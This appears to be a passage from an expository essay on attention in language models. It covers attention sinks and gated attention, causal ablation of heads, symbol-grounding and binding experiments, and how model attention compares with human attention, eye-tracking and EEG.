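If heads use sinks to do nothing, giving them another way to do nothing should make the sinks disappear. One method adds 1 to softmax's denominator. With three scores of −5, the weights then add up to about 0.02 instead of 1. Su and colleagues report that this change reduced the first token's share of attention from 65 to 3.3 per cent in one study.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary softmax and adds a gate after it. In the simplest version, the model computes a number between 0 and 1 from the vector at the current position and multiplies the head's whole output by it. A more detailed version has a separate gate for each number in the output. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the detailed version cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 per cent to 4.8 per cent, and the simple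 version to 7.3 per cent. Both also slightly improved the model's predictions.

Another comparison supports the explanation of sinks more directly. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could never close, the first token still received 45.1 per cent of the attention.

Alibaba has used gated attention in its Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 also uses it in some layers. Gating didn't have the same effect in the paper's experiments, but the models tested had only about a million parameters.

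Removing the sink makes a picture of the weights less misleading in one respect, but the gate means that a large weight can have little effect. A head could give "dog" a weight of 0.9 while a gate of 0.01 blocked almost all of the head's output.

### Removing or redirecting a head

Researchers get better evidence from causal interventions on the head. They can remove it by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output over many texts. Using the average usually disturbs later layers less. They can also redirect the head by moving its attention weight from one word to another, or by substituting the output it produced for a different text. If moving the weight from "Rex" to "Bella" changes which dog the model names next, the head was helping to determine the name.

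Kevin Wang and colleagues used such interventions in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to study how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Among the heads that gave a high weight to "Mary", they found some that made it more likely as the next word and others that made it less likely, so the weights alone wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of head.

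Removing a head may have little effect even if the head was contributing to the output, because other heads can compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that did most to produce "Mary", heads that had contributed little before partly replaced them.

### Induction heads and retrieval heads

Induction heads continue patterns that have occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Mr Okafor" and, a page later, the model reaches "Mr" again. A head in an earlier layer has added to the vector at "Okafor" the information that the previous token was "Mr". The induction head's query at the second "Mr" matches the key computed from that vector, so the head puts its attention weight on "Okafor" and makes it more likely as the next word.

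Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads appeared during training at about the same time as models suddenly got better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models took away much of this ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they can continue a pattern correctly even when none of its tokens refers to anything.

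Retrieval heads copy information from a long text into the answer. Wenhao Wu and colleagues identified them in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) by planting a sentence in a long, unrelated document and asking about it. They counted how often each head gave its largest weight to the token the model was copying into its answer. Fewer than 5 per cent of heads did this regularly. Removing those heads made models miss the planted sentence or invent an answer, while removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect.

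This is much stronger evidence than a picture of the weights, because it connects the heads to copying and includes a comparison with other heads. But a retrieval head could copy "cat" just as accurately if the planted sentence said that Rex was a cat, so its success doesn't depend on what Rex is.

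## Experiments on attention heads that link words to scenes

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that connect a word with the scene in which someone says it. They trained small models on records of conversations with children, using one set of tokens for what was happening and another for what people said. They tested whether a book in the scene made the models more likely to predict the spoken word "book".

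### Two tokens for every word

The records came from CHILDES, a collection of transcripts whose compilers often noted what was happening. In one example, a child says that their favourite animal is the horse, and a note adds that the child painted a picture of a horse. Wu and colleagues gave each word one token for notes and another for speech, so at the start of training the two tokens for "horse" had no more in common than the tokens for any two different words.

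For the test, they chose 100 common nouns and prepared ten short contexts for each. In one context for "book", a note reports that the child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured the surprisal of the spoken token "book" as the next word. They then replaced "book" in the note with each of the other 99 nouns, such as "toy", and measured the surprisal of the spoken "book" again. The grounding information gain for a noun *v* is the average difference:

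*G*(*v*) = average over contexts *c* and other nouns *u* of [*s*(*v* | *c* with *u* in the scene) − *s*(*v* | *c* with *v* in the scene)],

where *s* is the surprisal of the spoken word. If the model gives "book" a probability of 0.08 when the scene contains a book and 0.01 when it contains a toy, the surprisals are about 3.6 and 6.6 bits, and the gain is 3 bits.

The wording of the contexts matters a lot. *Test-Time Training Done Better* (Ma, 2025), a blog post about this experiment despite its title, describes an earlier version in which the child said "I love reading", which suggests a book whatever the scene contains. That version also put the scene token first, where it might have received attention merely because of its position, as an attention sink. The final contexts avoid both problems.

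In the transformers, surprisal kept falling during training when the scene matched but soon levelled off when it was mismatched, so the gain grew. Every model started from random weights, so none could have learned the connection from ordinary text beforehand.

### Whether co-occurrence explains the gain

Wu and colleagues tested whether the model had memorised pairs of tokens that often appear near each other, such as the two tokens for "book". They counted how many 512-token stretches of the training data contained both tokens of each noun, and checked how well the logarithm of this count predicted the noun's gain. In the transformers, R² rose sharply early in training and then fell, even though the gain continued to grow.

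A falling R² is fairly weak evidence by itself, since R² could also fall if the gain levelled off for common pairs while rarer ones caught up. Ma reports a more direct test, in which the team retrained a transformer after removing different proportions of the stretches of training data that contained both tokens of some noun. These stretches made up about a third of the data. The gain shrank as the team removed more of them, but it was still noticeable even when they had removed them all.

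This rules out memorised pairs as the whole explanation, but not word statistics in general. Notes and conversations about horses may both mention barns and riding. If the model has learned to connect the two tokens for "barn", that can help it connect the two tokens for "horse". A text model can learn that "sofa" and "couch" are similar in much the same way, without seeing them in the same passage.

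Ma also tried the test in reverse, using speech to predict a scene token. Surprisal rose during training in both conditions, because the models had not learned to predict in this direction, but it stayed lower when the speech matched the scene. Ma treats this as very weak evidence that the connection works both ways.

### Why an LSTM fails and Mamba-2 doesn't

Wu and colleagues also tested two kinds of network that don't use attention. An LSTM is a recurrent network that compresses everything it has processed so far into a state of fixed size. Mamba-2 is a state-space model, a newer type of network that also keeps a fixed-size state. Mamba-2 showed a clear gain, but the LSTM's gain was very small and followed the co-occurrence counts more closely as training continued.

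Wu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to its compressed state and its lack of a way to look up earlier information by content. Compression alone can't explain the failure, because Mamba-2 also compresses its state. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) shows that Mamba-type models can still retrieve information in two steps, as transformers do. A "gather" head condenses a segment of text into a single position, and an "aggregate" head then extracts what the answer needs. Mamba-type models do this less sharply and need more heads to match transformers' performance.

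Retrieval ability also varies among state-space models. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks could recall which items had appeared together. Transformers succeeded fully and Mamba came close, but two other state-space models, H3 and Hyena, failed. The important difference therefore seems to be how well a network can look things up, not whether it has attention.

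*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) gives another reason not to treat attention as essential. Li and Webb trained a plain multilayer network to complete sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". It learned to link names with attributes as reliably as a transformer did. However, it received all five tokens at once and did not have to compress them, so its success is compatible with Wu and colleagues' explanation of why the LSTM failed.

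### Removing the heads

To find the heads responsible for the gain, Wu and colleagues calculated the saliency of each attention link, which is its attention weight multiplied by the effect that a small change in that weight would have on the prediction error. They classified a head as an aggregate head if at least 30 per cent of its saliency was on the link from the scene noun to the position just before the spoken noun, and as a gather head if at least 30 per cent was on links from earlier tokens to the scene noun.

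After 20,000 training steps, a 12-layer transformer had on average about seven aggregate heads for a given context, mostly around layers 7 and 8. It had about six gather heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4. Wu and colleagues set the output of each group to zero and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads from each layer. The results for aggregate heads were:

| Training step | Surprisal, no heads removed | Aggregate heads removed | Random heads removed |
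|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 10,000 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| 20,000 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

By the last step, removing the aggregate heads made the right word roughly half as probable. Removing the gather heads did not cause this harm. Surprisal was 4.69, compared with 4.79 when the matching random heads were removed. Wu and colleagues suggest that the contexts were so simple that there was little to gather.

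Removing the aggregate heads was expected to do some harm, because they were selected for the influence of the link under study. The experiment also showed that the model had no good substitute for them and that their contribution grew during training.

### From notes to photographs

A second version of the experiment used photographs instead of notes. The text came from Visual Dialog, a dataset in which people ask and answer questions about a picture. A vision network called DINOv2 turned patches of each photograph into vectors, which the language model received instead of scene tokens. DINOv2 had learned from images without captions, so its vectors didn't already contain information from language. An image generator created mismatches by repainting the part of the photograph that showed the object.

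The matching photograph again lowered surprisal, but by less than a written caption did. After 300,000 steps, removing about 34 aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96. Removing random heads raised it to 8.11, so about a third of the increase was not specific to the aggregate heads. Nouns with more aggregate heads tended to have larger gains, but the number of heads accounted for no more than 25 per cent of the variation in gains.

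Wu and colleagues also looked at LLaVA-1.5, a full-scale model with seven billion parameters, and found many heads with the aggregate pattern. They didn't systematically test what happens without these heads, so the causal evidence comes from small models trained for the experiment. LLaVA's image vectors also already carry linguistic information, because they come from CLIP, which learned from captions. Information about an object may also be stored in patches outside the object.

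### Heads that follow a comic strip

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, intervened on a much more capable model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads. They showed it comic strips with six panels in a row and asked about each panel in turn. They scored each head by the average attention weight it gave to the panel being asked about, and selected the 100 heads with the highest scores. When the model described a whole strip, the attention of these heads moved from panel to panel along with the description.

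To test whether the heads affected the description, Gandikota and Bau blocked them from attending to any panel except one, then asked the model to name the main event in the strip. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet, judged which panel the answer matched best. Across 3,000 trials, the answer matched the chosen panel 83.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent by chance. When they redirected 100 other heads instead, it matched 14.6 per cent of the time. Redirecting all 1,152 heads produced mostly nonsense, so the effect depended on leaving the other heads alone.

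The researchers could also change the chosen panel every 50 tokens while the model was writing. The model still numbered its descriptions 1, 2, 3, but described the panels in the researchers' order. In photographs, directing the heads to an object made the model name that kind of object 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25.9 per cent when other heads were directed to it. The method worked less well for small objects.

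Some models lack heads like these. Redirection rates exceeded 60 per cent in three other families of models, but were no higher than 39 per cent in two LLaVA models and 8.3 per cent in Bunny-3B. In the models with weak results, the vision network stayed fixed while the model learned to use images, whereas in the others it was trained together with the language model. Gandikota and Bau suggest this difference as a possible explanation, but only as a hypothesis, since the models also differ in other ways. LLaVA's weak results are a reason for caution about the aggregate patterns that Wu and colleagues found in the same family, because a head can have the right attention pattern without giving much control over the answer.

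### What happens before and after the gaze

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up study of vision-language models (VLMs), shows that the gaze heads perform only one step of a longer process. In its main task, each panel contains a shape with a letter inside, and the model has to name the letter inside a particular shape, such as the star.

The researchers copied activations from one run of the model into another that had a different image and question. Suppose the answer is in panel 5 in the first run and panel 2 in the second. If the copied activations contain the first run's answer, the second run should output the letter from the first image. If they contain only a location, it should output the letter in panel 5 of its own image. Using this method, Gandikota and colleagues identified four groups of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B:

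- Sixteen binding heads match the word "star" with the right panel and produce a pointer to its location. Copying their output moved the answer to the other panel in 85.9 per cent of cases.
- Sixteen relay heads carry the pointer from the word "star" to the position where the answer is due.
- Thirty-two gaze heads use the pointer to read what is in the panel.
- Sixteen language heads determine the language of the answer.

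To separate reading from naming, Gandikota and colleagues asked the model about coloured shapes in English, German, French and Chinese. They replaced the output of its gaze heads with the output from a run with a different image and language. The model then named the shape from the other image in 82.0 per cent of cases, but always in the language of the original question. Copying the output of the language heads instead changed the language in 95.3 per cent of cases and never changed the shape. The gaze heads evidently supply something closer to a concept than to a word.

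The follow-up also chose its gaze heads by their causal effect instead of by where they attended. Its 32 heads successfully controlled which panel the model read 74.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent for the original 100. A smaller set may have been enough partly because reading letters is a narrower task than describing comics.

When several panels contain the right shape, the model has to keep track of which ones it has already listed. It writes a comma after each letter, and the activations at that comma record how far along the strip it has got. When the researchers blocked information from the last letter to the last comma, the model repeated that letter in 67.8 per cent of cases. The original experiment on comics had bypassed this tracking by forcing the gaze heads to read a panel that the model had not selected.

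### How text models bind names to attributes

Text-only models face a similar problem whenever a passage mentions several people or things. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) use the example of a passage saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, a model has to bind Bob to Thailand, in addition to representing which people and countries were mentioned.

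Feng and Steinhardt found that models do this by adding a kind of label to the activations:

activations at "Alice" ≈ **f**(Alice) + **b**₁ and activations at "France" ≈ **g**(France) + **c**₁

activations at "Bob" ≈ **f**(Bob) + **b**₂ and activations at "Thailand" ≈ **g**(Thailand) + **c**₂

The vectors **f** and **g** depend on the word, while **b** and **c** depend only on which pair the word belongs to. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the matching label.

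They estimated the difference between the first and second labels by averaging over many passages, and used it to swap the labels of the two countries. A LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters then answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second. When they swapped the labels of the people too, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy rose to 0.97 and 0.99. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect.

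Later work suggests that the labels reflect the order in which things are mentioned. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a model asked about the second of three boxes can use the box's position in the order to find the second fruit. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order isn't enough for long lists. With 20 pairs such as "Ann loves pie", it worked well at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20 per cent of behaviour in the middle. The models also used content, such as the name "Ann", to find the matching item, and direct pointers to the answer.

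*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that training on images shifts a model from binding by order towards binding by content, which is less easily disrupted. A model can also use an object's location in a picture as its label. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, showed an earlier Qwen model four objects and asked for the colour of one of them. When they swapped the location labels of two objects in the relevant layers, the model gave the other object's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases.

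Binding does not require the words to refer to anything. It tracks which name goes with which attribute, and it works equally well for cities and for meaningless strings. In Li and Webb's experiment, the names and attributes were arbitrary tokens, paired anew in each sequence, yet the model still developed binding labels. Variety in the training data mattered. Swapping the labels changed the answer 23 per cent of the time when the vocabulary had only five tokens, but nearly always when it was larger.

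### A link to the world or to another input

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment with notes "can be naturally viewed" as a study of symbol binding, and this seems the better description. The scene token for "horse" is a typed word, and the aggregate heads connect it to another word. If both "horse" tokens had stood for cows and both "cow" tokens had stood for horses, every surprisal in the experiment would have been the same.

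The researchers also present their work as closer to Harnad's original idea than earlier studies, because it tests causes instead of correlations between words and parts of images. But they manipulated a connection inside the network, while the cause in Harnad's account is an object in the world, such as a horse. The notes do depend on real scenes, through the people who watched and described them, just as any text depends on its writers. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) therefore considers it an open question whether the model grounded the words itself or used grounding already present in the human text.

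The experiment with photographs is better evidence of a connection to the world. A photograph of a book depends on the book whether or not anyone describes it, and DINOv2 was trained without captions. However, Gandikota and Bau tested their gaze heads on strips of invented scenes made by an image generator, and the heads work the same way on an invented cat as on a photographed one. Any connection between an image patch and a real cat therefore has to come from the camera and from how training shaped the model's response to such patches, not from the heads.

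An image might ground something even if it is just one more input, since human brains also receive only signals from the eyes and other senses. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, asks how the electrical potentials and chemical compounds in our own skulls acquire meaning. Whatever the answer, it can't require a brain to have contact with objects except through its inputs.

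On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, whether the model's states connect to the world depends on what training selected those states to do. The model that Wu and colleagues trained on photographs learned to predict what people said about them. People usually name what is there, so, as with the state for capital cities, the model may track books or it may track when people say "book", and finding the heads that carry the information doesn't settle which.

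The heads are relevant to Cojocariu's objection that nothing in the world controls a language model's state for "fire" in the way that a passing fly controls a frog's detector. When Wu and colleagues had the object in a photograph repainted, the model became less likely to produce the object's name, partly because of the aggregate heads. If a live camera replaced the stored photographs, a real object coming into view could have the same kind of effect. That would answer Cojocariu's objection, but it would not satisfy Harnad's requirement of action.

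## Human attention and model attention compared

Gaze heads are named for the way their attention weights move from panel to panel of a comic strip, much as a reader's eyes do. Whether the similarity goes further depends on what human attention is, which psychologists and philosophers have disagreed about for more than a century. The comparison matters for reference because attention helps people connect words to things. Someone who hears "that dog is Rex" has to attend to the right dog to learn which one Rex is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* describes the philosopher John Campbell's attempt to use attention to explain how words such as "that" refer.

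### Limited capacity

In *Attention*, the philosopher Wayne Wu (2024) traces modern research on the subject to the 1950s, when Colin Cherry played people a different voice in each ear and asked them to repeat one of them. They could report little about the other beyond basic features such as pitch. Donald Broadbent concluded that the brain can fully process only some of what the senses deliver, and that a filter blocks the rest before the brain works out what it means. This can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes notice their own name in the voice they are ignoring. Psychologists have mostly stopped looking for a single fixed filter, but many still hold that people need attention because the brain's capacity is limited.

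In *From Cognition to Computation*, Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024) point out that attention in a transformer doesn't have this purpose, since the network can process all parts of its input in parallel. For example, people doing a visual search for a red E among red Fs and green Es take longer with each extra letter. An attention head compares its query with every key in the same step, so extra letters add no steps.

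They can still make the result worse. Suppose the key for the red E scores 5, after the usual scaling, and every other key scores 0. With *n* other letters, the weight on the E is

*e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + *n*),

which is 0.94 for 10 letters and 0.13 for 1,000. Training can counteract this by widening the gap between the scores. The model as a whole also has a limit that is closer to a person's, because it can take in only a certain amount of text at once.

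Selection doesn't require limited capacity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a competition can pick one winner however many competitors there are. According to one influential theory, things in view compete for processing in the brain, and the person's current task influences which ones win. Softmax works somewhat like this, since raising one position's score lowers the weight of every other position, and the query determines which keys score well. This is probably the closest match between a single attention head and a theory of human attention, although the theory describes many simultaneous competitions at different levels of the brain, while a head performs one calculation.

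### Goals, salience and past learning

Wu uses the fable of a hungry donkey halfway between two identical bales of hay to show how different influences can direct attention. The donkey will starve unless something makes it select one bale. It might decide to go left, which would be top-down control by a goal, or the sun might suddenly light up one bale, which would be bottom-up control by salience. Past learning also influences attention, since people tend to keep attending to the kinds of things that once brought them a large reward.

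Zhao and colleagues argue that attention in a transformer comes entirely from learned patterns, without the interplay of goals and salience found in people. This seems right for a single head, whose weights stay fixed after training, so its behaviour looks most like the effect of past reward on human attention. The argument is less convincing for the whole model, because an instruction can direct the model's later attention, much as an experimenter's instruction directs a participant's. If someone asks Qwen3-VL about the fifth panel of a comic strip instead of the second, the gaze heads shift their attention to the fifth. Unlike the model, a participant can also get bored and choose to look at something else.

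### Selection for action

Not all selection is attention. Cells in the retina respond to some wavelengths of light and not to others, but nobody would say that they are attending. In Wu's view, attention involves a subject who selects something in order to respond to it. Wu, in *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, puts this as a sufficient condition:

If S selects X to guide a response, then S attends to X.

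Here S is a person or an animal, and the response can be mental, such as committing X to memory. Wu argues that psychologists rely on this condition whenever they design an experiment, because they get people to attend to something by giving them a task that requires selecting it. The philosopher Sebastian Watzl objects that people can carry out habits inattentively even when they have to select a target. Wu replies that habits involve automatic attention, which people often don't notice in themselves.

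An attention head is a poor candidate for S because, like a cell in the retina, it is a part that selects but has no responses of its own to guide. The whole model is a better candidate. When Gandikota and Bau redirected the gaze heads to another panel, the model usually described that panel, so what these heads select guides the model's response. But Wu means mental selection, so the condition applies to a language model only if the model has a mind. An unfamiliar design doesn't by itself rule this out. Wu notes that scientists attribute attention to bees, which lack the neocortex that most primate research has focused on, because bees can respond selectively to a location.

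Wu (2025), in *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, adds that attention is a phenomenon researchers are trying to explain, not an explanatory mechanism. If so, the transformer operation at most partly explains how a model selects things, and calling it "attention" doesn't make it the same phenomenon as human attention.

### The front page of the mind

In Watzl's theory, which doesn't tie attention to action, attention is the activity of moving mental states up and down in an order of prominence, or of keeping them where they are. *Structures of the Mind* compares a person's mental life to a newspaper, in which a worry about money may be on the front page while the hum of the fridge is in the small print. A mental state is on the front page because of its relation to everything further back. Watzl suggests in *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom* that organising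 the mind in this way lets people adjust their behaviour flexibly as they and the world change.

A head's weights also form an order of priority. But a large model has thousands of heads, each with its own order at every position in the text, and the attention formula doesn't combine these orders into one. The heads also rank positions in the input, whereas Watzl's order ranks the parts of a mental life. A better analogue might be the notes that many models write before they answer. A model planning a dog's meals could put "check for kidney disease" at the top of its list and move it down once it has checked. The order of the list would affect what the model did next.

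Christopher Mole's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, goes further and locates attention in the whole system. Mole compares attention to unison in an orchestra, which no single player can produce. A person attends when all the processes relevant to a task work together on it, so no single brain process is attention. On this theory, none of a model's heads would be its attention.

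### Joint attention

When a parent in a park says "dog" while a dog, a ball and a bench are in view, the child can work out what the word refers to by following the parent's eyes. Two people share joint attention when they attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so. Human beings are well suited to this, as Zhao and colleagues describe. Human eyes, unlike those of chimpanzees, have whites that make it easy to see where someone is looking, and even young children are very sensitive to other people's gaze. People invite others to share attention by looking back and forth between them and an object. Such exchanges help children develop language and an understanding of other minds.

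Nothing in an attention head corresponds to joint attention. Joint attention can't occur during pretraining either, because the text is already finished and its writers can't check what the model is attending to. The closest analogue occurs when a user interacts with a complete system, such as a chatbot. A user might circle one of two dogs in a photograph and ask what breed "this one" is, and the chatbot might ask whether the user means the dog with the red collar. They can then correct each other until their words concern the same part of the picture. This has the practical effect of joint attention, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is aware of what the user is attending to.

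It is also unclear how much joint attention is needed to learn the simplest words. The model that Vong and colleagues trained on one child's recordings learned many everyday words without a built-in mechanism for following gaze. But if the child wearing the camera tended to turn towards whatever a parent was talking about, joint attention had already helped pair words with objects in the recordings.

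### Eye movements in reading

Human and model attention can be compared numerically during reading, because an eye tracker can measure how long a person looks at each word. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) used eye-tracking recordings of 12 native English speakers. The participants read sentences from film reviews to judge whether the opinion was favourable, and sentences from Wikipedia to find a particular relation, such as who had founded a company. The researchers ranked the words twice, by average viewing time and by the attention they received in early language models such as BERT. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

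The correlation between human and model attention depended heavily on how the model's attention was measured. It was weak or absent when the weights in BERT's last layer were averaged. By that layer, each position already mixes information from many words. Attention flow gave much stronger correlations. This method treats the weights in successive layers as pipes of different widths and calculates how much could flow back to each input word. Except for very short sentences, the correlation was about 0.6 for film reviews and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Wikipedia.

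These figures are less impressive given that, on film reviews, a simple measure of word rarity matched human attention better than the transformers did. So did the E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements that psychologists built by hand. Among nouns alone, the correlation between human attention and attention flow was only 0.16. Much of the overall agreement may therefore come from differences between kinds of words, since both people and models give little attention to words like "of".

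Training BERT further on the readers' tasks, judging reviews or finding relations, left its correlations with human attention about the same. The transformers also matched ordinary reading better than reading for a task. People evidently change how they read to suit their purpose, while further training leaves most of BERT's attention patterns unchanged.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) included newer models in *OASST-ETC Dataset*. They tracked the eyes of 24 people who read two answers to the same question and chose the better one. The attention of BERT and its relatives matched the readers' best in the first layer. Models that generate text, such as Llama and Mistral, mostly matched best in the middle and upper layers, and less well overall. Llama 3 and 3.1 had lower correlations with the readers than earlier, weaker versions did, and the Llama 3.1 model with only pretraining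 generally matched them better than the version trained to follow instructions. Three models that developers use to score answers had attention more like the readers' when they received the question along with the answer.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues suggest that BERT does better because it can use the words on both sides of a word, as people can. The difference may also come partly from adding up the attention each word receives, which favours early words, whatever they mean, in a model that works from left to right. In such a model, the first word of a 50-word answer can receive attention from all 50 positions, and the last word only from its own.

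Word length is another problem. Across all the answers, it had a correlation of 0.43 with total reading time, because long words take longer to read. Models often split long words into several tokens, and the researchers added those tokens' attention together, so a model's attention could match people's reading times merely because long words have more tokens. For most comparisons, the researchers also used whichever layer matched the readers best, which raises the score somewhat by luck.

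Even if a model's attention matched human gaze perfectly, we would learn little about reference. A reader who looks at the word "Rex" is looking at ink or pixels, and the direction of their gaze doesn't make their thought about a dog. Gaze data can still be useful to developers. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025) reviews attempts to build it into models, including one that improved answers to questions about a text by using gaze data to mask the model's attention. Such results show that a model can use information from human gaze, but they don't show that the model already used the text as people do.

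### Heads that resemble brain signals

Researchers often treat a match between a network and the brain as a sign that the two perform similar computations. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this inference in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* by removing the attention heads that best matched human brain signals.

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw seven icons in a row and chose the eighth from four options. The icons followed one of eight patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. During 400 such trials, researchers recorded eye movements and electrical activity on the scalp (EEG). Pinier and colleagues gave 17 language models a version of the task with words or symbols in place of the icons, showing them three solved examples first. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and included versions of Llama and Qwen. Llama-3.1-70B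 got 70.5 per cent of the answers right.

An EEG waveform can't be compared with a head's output number by number. Pinier and colleagues instead compared how each system distinguished the patterns. For patterns *p* and *q*, they calculated

*D*(*p*, *q*) = 1 − *r*(**e**ₚ, **e**_q),

where **e**ₚ is the average waveform at the front of the head after the eyes came to rest on part of a sequence with pattern *p*, and *r* is the correlation between the two waveforms. Eight patterns make 28 pairs. They also calculated how different each head's output was for the same 28 pairs. A head's brain score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists, so it is high if the head and the brain find the same patterns alike.

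The researchers measured each attention head's causal importance by scrambling the pattern in a prompt and then inserting the output that the head produces when the pattern is intact. If this made the right answer more probable, the head was helping to produce it. They used a fast approximation of this test for most models.

The correlation between the two scores averaged only 0.017 across the 17 models and never exceeded 0.077. Brain scores correlated slightly more strongly with how well a head represented the abstract pattern regardless of language and format. That correlation averaged 0.10, but it varied from 0.33 in one model to −0.20 in another.

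Pinier and colleagues then removed heads in order of each score, starting with the highest, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads:

| Heads removed | Peak loss beyond random removal (percentage points) | Share of heads removed at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Most causally important | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Best at representing the pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
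| Most like the brain signal | 12.8 | 24.5% |

The causally important heads had an advantage in this test, since the researchers had chosen them for their effect on the answer. In 15 of the 17 models, removing the brain-like heads still did more harm than removing random heads. The brain score is also based on only 28 comparisons from one group average, and noise in a measure pushes its correlations towards zero. Using another brain signal might have identified different heads. Even so, using this score to find the causally important heads would have missed most of them.

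### Looking where people look

Many of the brain-like heads fell into two groups. "Repetition" heads gave most of their attention to symbols that occurred more than once, such as the second A in AAABAAA. "Novelty" heads gave more attention to a symbol that occurred only once, such as the B. Pinier and colleagues compared the attention of both groups with how long people had looked at each of the seven positions in each pattern. The attention of novelty heads correlated with human gaze in every model. The average correlation was 0.373 for novelty heads and −0.285 for repetition heads.

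Removing the repetition heads lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads did. Removing the novelty heads usually did less harm than removing random heads, and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.3 points beyond random removal. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 novelty heads lowered accuracy only from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent, whereas removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50 per cent. To check whether the novelty heads were specialised for some other purpose, the researchers tried eight more tasks, including finding information in a text and working out what pronouns refer to. Removing novelty heads did less harm than was typical for random heads on seven of these tasks, and about the same on the eighth.

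The novelty heads' attention may resemble human gaze simply because, in five of the eight patterns, the symbol that occurs once is also the answer. The correlation between novelty heads and gaze averaged 0.47 on these five patterns and 0.12 on the other three. The experiment can't show whether people looked at this symbol because it was the answer or because it occurred only once. The causally important heads also tended to attend to it on the same five patterns, so where a head attends doesn't show whether the model uses the information there.

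Pinier and colleagues suggest that the novelty pattern may come from the model's design and training, since softmax makes even an unimportant head put its weight somewhere. They also normalised the weights over the seven symbols, so a head could count as a novelty head even if most of its total weight went to an attention sink. An attention sink wouldn't explain why the remaining weight favours unusual symbols. Other heads may also have compensated for the loss of the novelty heads.

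Other studies have linked similarity to the brain more closely with usefulness. Pinier and colleagues cite one in which the parts of a model that responded most to language were both brain-like and important to its performance, and another in which training a model to be a poor match for brain activity made it perform worse. These results are compatible with Pinier and colleagues' own, because selecting parts that respond to language is different from ranking attention heads by how well they match brain signals on one task.

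A shared pattern of attention is therefore good evidence that two systems respond to the same feature of the input, such as a long word or an odd symbol, but weak evidence that they use it in the same way. The absence of a shared pattern is equally weak evidence that their functions differ. The heads that contributed most to the right answer matched human gaze only about half as well as the novelty heads did. Researchers can use similarity to human gaze to choose which heads to test, but they still have to test them.

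### Whether attention can be rational

People sometimes criticise each other for what they attend to. An employer who reads only the surnames on a pile of CVs, for example, can be faulted for more than being unobservant. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) consider whether anyone could criticise a language model's attention in the same way. They raise the question while arguing that language models, if they think at all, think only by association and never by inference.

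Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish associations from inferences by what can change them. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel nauseated by its smell even after learning that poison caused the illness. Reasons don't affect this association, but it weakens if the person repeatedly smells lutefisk without getting sick, or if the smell is paired with something pleasant. An inference can change in response to a reason. They argue that further pretraining works like the treatments that weaken an association, and that human feedback works like giving a reason.

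Conversation is a harder case for Gottlieb and colleagues. If a user tells a chatbot that Baltimore is not in Texas, the chatbot may stop calling it the capital of Texas, which looks like a response to a reason. They reply that a system can act for a reason only if it believes the reason, that a model's beliefs would have to be stored in its weights, and that the weights don't change during a conversation. The claim about where beliefs are stored is open to question, because they count passing judgements as thoughts alongside lasting beliefs, and a model's activations might hold a passing judgement about Baltimore without any change in its weights.

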